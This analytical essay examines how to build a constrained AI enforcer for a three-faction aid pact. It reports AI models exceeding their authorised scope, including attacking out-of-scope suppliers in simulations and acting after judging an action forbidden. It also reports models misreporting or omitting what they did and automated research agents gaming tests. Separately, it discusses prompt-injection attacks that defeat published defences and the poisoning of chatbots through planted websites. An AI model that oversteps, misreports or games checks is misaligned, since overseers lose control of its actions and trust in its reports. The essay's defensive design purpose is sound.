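A model that understands the rules perfectly may still do things that nobody authorised. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The Wall Street Journal report that the article summarises did not name the two evaluations.

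Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off behind the decision. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, but it also pressed on without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. The reserve has the same difficulty, because training that teaches the enforcer to pursue a violation when records are missing may also teach it to act on suspicions the pact doesn't cover.

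OpenAI caught the problem before release, which speaks well of its tests. But tests of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had produced conflicting results. OpenAI reported that Astra kept within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AI Security Institute put both models into simulated cybersecurity tasks to see whether they would attack software suppliers that nobody had put in scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. Sometimes Astra continued after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. In some runs it concluded that an action was outside the limits but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

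The institute tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that the model may have suspected it was in a simulation. The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. They suggest that good behaviour on one kind of task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another, so the factions should test the enforcer's restraint on the reserve's own work.

Later models improved in some respects. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for operating desktop software, is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.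 OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

An enforcer has fewer opportunities to exceed its authority than a general agent if the factions restrict what it can do. It needs no internet connection, and a small checking program can reject any output except "allow", "refer to the tribunal" or "freeze under clause X". Separate software, not the model, should record the enforcer's actions. The checking program can confirm that clause X exists and permits a freeze, but it can't check whether the clause applies. An enforcer could still order a "preventive" freeze under a real clause on the grounds that nothing in the pact explicitly forbids one.

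### Repairing known failures

The best evidence that developers can repair such faults is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures in small public models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. Three of the ten matter directly to the reserve: making claims that a source doesn't support, following instructions hidden in a document, and letting a person's group affect the answer. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and tried again after seeing the score.

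The score measures the fraction of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closes. Raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1 closes half the gap. The team combined several tests by taking the geometric mean of these fractions, so a poor result on any one test sharply lowers the combined score. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. A method that makes no progress on one test gets a combined score of zero.

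All ten failures became less common, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on the seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 recorded runs, for example by building training data that imitated the test.

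The factions could score the enforcer in the same way, using one test from each, so that A and B can't raise the score by sacrificing C's cases. Chen and colleagues found that training against a single test didn't produce a general improvement, which is another reason to use all three. But A could then keep the score at zero by submitting cases that no honest model would pass, so each faction would have to justify the expected answers to its cases from the text.

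The ten failures did not include exceeding one's authority, but they did include a related one, seeking power by covert or harmful means. Chen and colleagues chose failures that are widely studied and that a released model might plausibly show, and they could use tests fixed in advance to check whether a repair had worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concerns work that is harder to check, and argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if none of the systems intends sabotage. The factions can build a test for hidden instructions, but they can test whether an enforcer reads clause 4 as they meant it only to the extent that they agree on what they meant.

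### Evidence that the factions control

The enforcer's only evidence that a ship has arrived is a file recording the arrival, and the faction that wants the payment approved may own the port.

Sensors that sign their readings make later tampering detectable. A weighbridge at the port can hold a private key in a tamper-responsive module and use it to sign each reading together with the time, the device's serial number and a counter. If B alters a reading, the signature no longer matches, and if B deletes one, the counter skips a number. But the signature shows only which device made the reading, so A can still get a validly signed weight for a lorry full of sand.

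The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the most developed system of this kind. Its stations monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions, sample the air for radioactive particles, and sign their data, which all member states can receive. Several Russian radiation stations stopped transmitting within days of a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, and the treaty organisation said that the operators had reported communication problems. Signing data doesn't keep a station transmitting, so a pact needs a rule for missing data. The treaty also leaves the final judgement on whether an event was a nuclear test to the member states, whereas the factions want a machine to make that kind of judgement.

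Cross-checks make forgery harder by comparing records kept by different parties. A payment for rice should match the supplier's accounts, the ship's papers, and the records of the port's weighbridge and the receiving warehouse. Suppose that one disputed shipment in ten is fake, and that the warehouse sends a receipt for 95 per cent of real shipments and, through error or bribery, for 5 per cent of fake ones. If the receipt arrives, the chance that the shipment is fake falls from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 68 per cent. If a second record of the same quality, from an independent source, is also missing, the chance rises to 98 per cent. A record from A's own port adds nothing if A would produce it whether or not the shipment was real.

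Whether 68 per cent is enough for a freeze depends on the harm each mistake would do. If a wrongful freeze is nine times as harmful as a missed violation, the enforcer should freeze only when it is more than 90 per cent sure, because at exactly 90 per cent the two expected harms are equal. The factions can write that threshold into the pact. A language model's estimate of its certainty may be unreliable, so a separate program could calculate the probability from rates the factions have agreed on, leaving the model to classify the documents.

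The burden of proof determines who loses when a record is missing. If the accuser must prove a violation, A can avoid punishment by filing nothing. If the spender must prove that a payment was lawful, B can get C punished by deleting C's receipts. The second rule suits the reserve better because the spender is best able to collect the evidence, but C then needs proof that it filed on time. It can send every record to several sites and keep their signed acknowledgements. The 98 per cent figure also depends on the independence assumption, so it no longer holds if B can suppress both the warehouse receipt and the second record.

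### Documents written to mislead

A filed document may contain false claims, or its author may have written it to manipulate the model that reads it. It may include text addressed to the model, such as an instruction to approve a payment. Or its wording may push the verdict in one direction without a human reader noticing.

Developers have made models more resistant to malicious instructions and to prompts that induce errors. Help Net Security reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.1 Terra held up well against malicious instructions, and gives figures for a wider internal test of error-inducing prompts. With little reasoning, GPT-6.1 Terra failed on 16.7 per cent of these prompts, down from 53.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. At its highest level of reasoning, it failed on 4.3 per cent. OpenAI suggests using it to read incoming invoices and enter them into accounting software. This is close to the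 enforcer's work, but rival factions are more likely than suppliers to study the software for weaknesses.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one, and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. The original evaluations of most of those defences had reported almost no successful attacks. The factions should assume that a rival with time and a copy of the enforcer will eventually find a document that misleads it.

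The factions can limit the damage from misleading text in an invoice by dividing the work. One model reads the invoice, without knowing the rules or the parties, and fills in a form with the goods, amount, date and supplier. A checking program rejects anything that doesn't fit the form. The enforcer then judges the case from the form and never reads the supplier's prose. Misleading text can still corrupt an entry, for instance by getting cement recorded as rice, but every faction can compare the entry with the invoice, and a cross-check with the weighbridge or warehouse may also catch the error. However, the enforcer loses any detail that the form has no space for.

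The enforcer may also consult material outside the file, such as whether anybody has "declared" a shortage. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that states could plant false evidence of how the parties have applied a treaty. It cites 2025 studies of the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least 33 per cent of the time. The paper suggests that agents could rely only on authenticated records. For the reserve, a "declared" shortage could mean one on a signed list from a body the factions name in the pact.

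### Drift, resets and the original as judge

Even with frozen weights, an enforcer that keeps notes on earlier cases may let one lenient verdict lead to another. A could exploit this by filing a series of doubtful payments, each slightly more doubtful than the last. Resetting the enforcer before every case prevents this, because it then starts from the signed package with no memory of earlier cases.

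A fresh copy, however, can't notice that A has split one forbidden purchase into forty small ones. A checked program can give it running totals, and the factions can sign a list of precedents each quarter. For work that needs a long memory, Forethought's essay on lock-in suggests that other AI systems with less accumulated context should supervise the long-running one and retest it often. These supervisors may not understand every decision, but they could block a catastrophic one.

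For important or unfamiliar cases, the essay proposes bringing back several copies of the original system and briefing them in different ways. Some copies could comment on how to brief the others, and then all would discuss the case. In the reserve, a faction would try to control the briefing, so each faction could brief one copy, much as lawyers address a court. If all three copies reach the same verdict, the briefings probably made little difference. Otherwise, the case goes to the tribunal. The essay also suggests a majority vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds, which cancels random drift but not drift that affects all of them in the same way.

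The original model gets out of date as suppliers change, prices rise, and a new kind of aid payment appears that the factions didn't foresee when they trained it. When they replace it, they can use it to help judge its successor by running both on last quarter's 3,000 cases and examining only those where the verdicts differ. If there are 40 of those, a person who spends ten minutes on each needs about seven hours, instead of the 500 needed to review all 3,000. This comparison won't reveal cases that both models get wrong.

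This use of the original conflicts with the earlier idea of publishing each retired model's weights. Any faction can practise against a model whose weights are public, so the old model would no longer be a safe judge of new disputes. The factions would have to keep one original sealed, with the guards and doubts that this involves, or use it only on cases filed before its weights became public.

After every update to the weights, the factions also have to repeat nearly every earlier check. They need new signatures, a new expected measurement, a new training record, new tests and a new search for hidden aims. They can't assume that good behaviour has carried over. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the model it was meant to replace, and thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the GPT-6.2 models' refusals after their resistance to manipulation had declined. If only the instructions change,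 the weights and the training record remain valid, but the factions have to repeat all the tests. They might therefore prefer a slightly outdated enforcer to one they have to verify every quarter, even though keeping a model longer gives cheats more time to practise.

### Panels of rival models

Each faction could build its own model instead of agreeing on one. The three models would judge every case separately, and a freeze would need two votes or all three. C would then have one judge it trusts. Running one model at several sites, by contrast, exposes a host that tampers but repeats the model's mistakes at every site.

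If each of three models gives the wrong verdict in 1 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent of cases. If instead a tenth of each model's errors are on cases that all three get wrong, the whole panel fails together in 0.1 per cent of cases. Independent errors add about 0.02 per cent, for a total of about 0.12 per cent. At 3,000 verdicts a quarter, that is almost four wrong verdicts instead of about one, and three of them come from the shared errors.

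The table also covers the case where A has rigged its own model to excuse A and condemn C, while the other two models err independently.

| | Independent errors | A tenth of errors shared | A's model rigged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two votes freeze: innocent C frozen | 0.03% | 0.12% | 2.0% |
| Two votes freeze: guilty A escapes | 0.03% | 0.12% | 2.0% |
| Three votes freeze: innocent C frozen | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
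| Three votes freeze: guilty A escapes | 3.0% | 2.8% | 100% |

Under the two-vote rule, a rigged model can't decide a case alone, but its vote prevails if either of the others makes an error that matches it. As with key shares, requiring unanimity lets A block its own punishment, while requiring only two votes lets A and B together freeze C, whose model can then serve only as a witness.

Engineers have long known that independence is hard to achieve. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program was right on more than 99 per cent of a million tests. If their failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on about 126 of the tests. This happened on 1,255 tests,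 and on two of them eight programs failed together. The students had often made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

Language models may have more in common than those students, because their makers train them on much of the same public text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the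 models become more capable.

These figures don't give the shared fraction that the panel needs. Two models that both get a yes-or-no verdict wrong always agree, so the panel needs to know how often they are wrong about the same case. The factions can measure this on their sealed cases by comparing how often two models fail together with the product of their separate failure rates. But this would cover only ordinary mistakes. A document that A writes to mislead its own copy of one model may also mislead the others, and an unclear clause may lead all three to the same unintended reading.

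C has the hardest choice in building its member of the panel. If it adapts a public model that A or B also used, the judges will share more errors. If it trains a weaker model from scratch, its judge will make more mistakes, and under a three-vote rule any mistake that favours a guilty faction will let that faction go.
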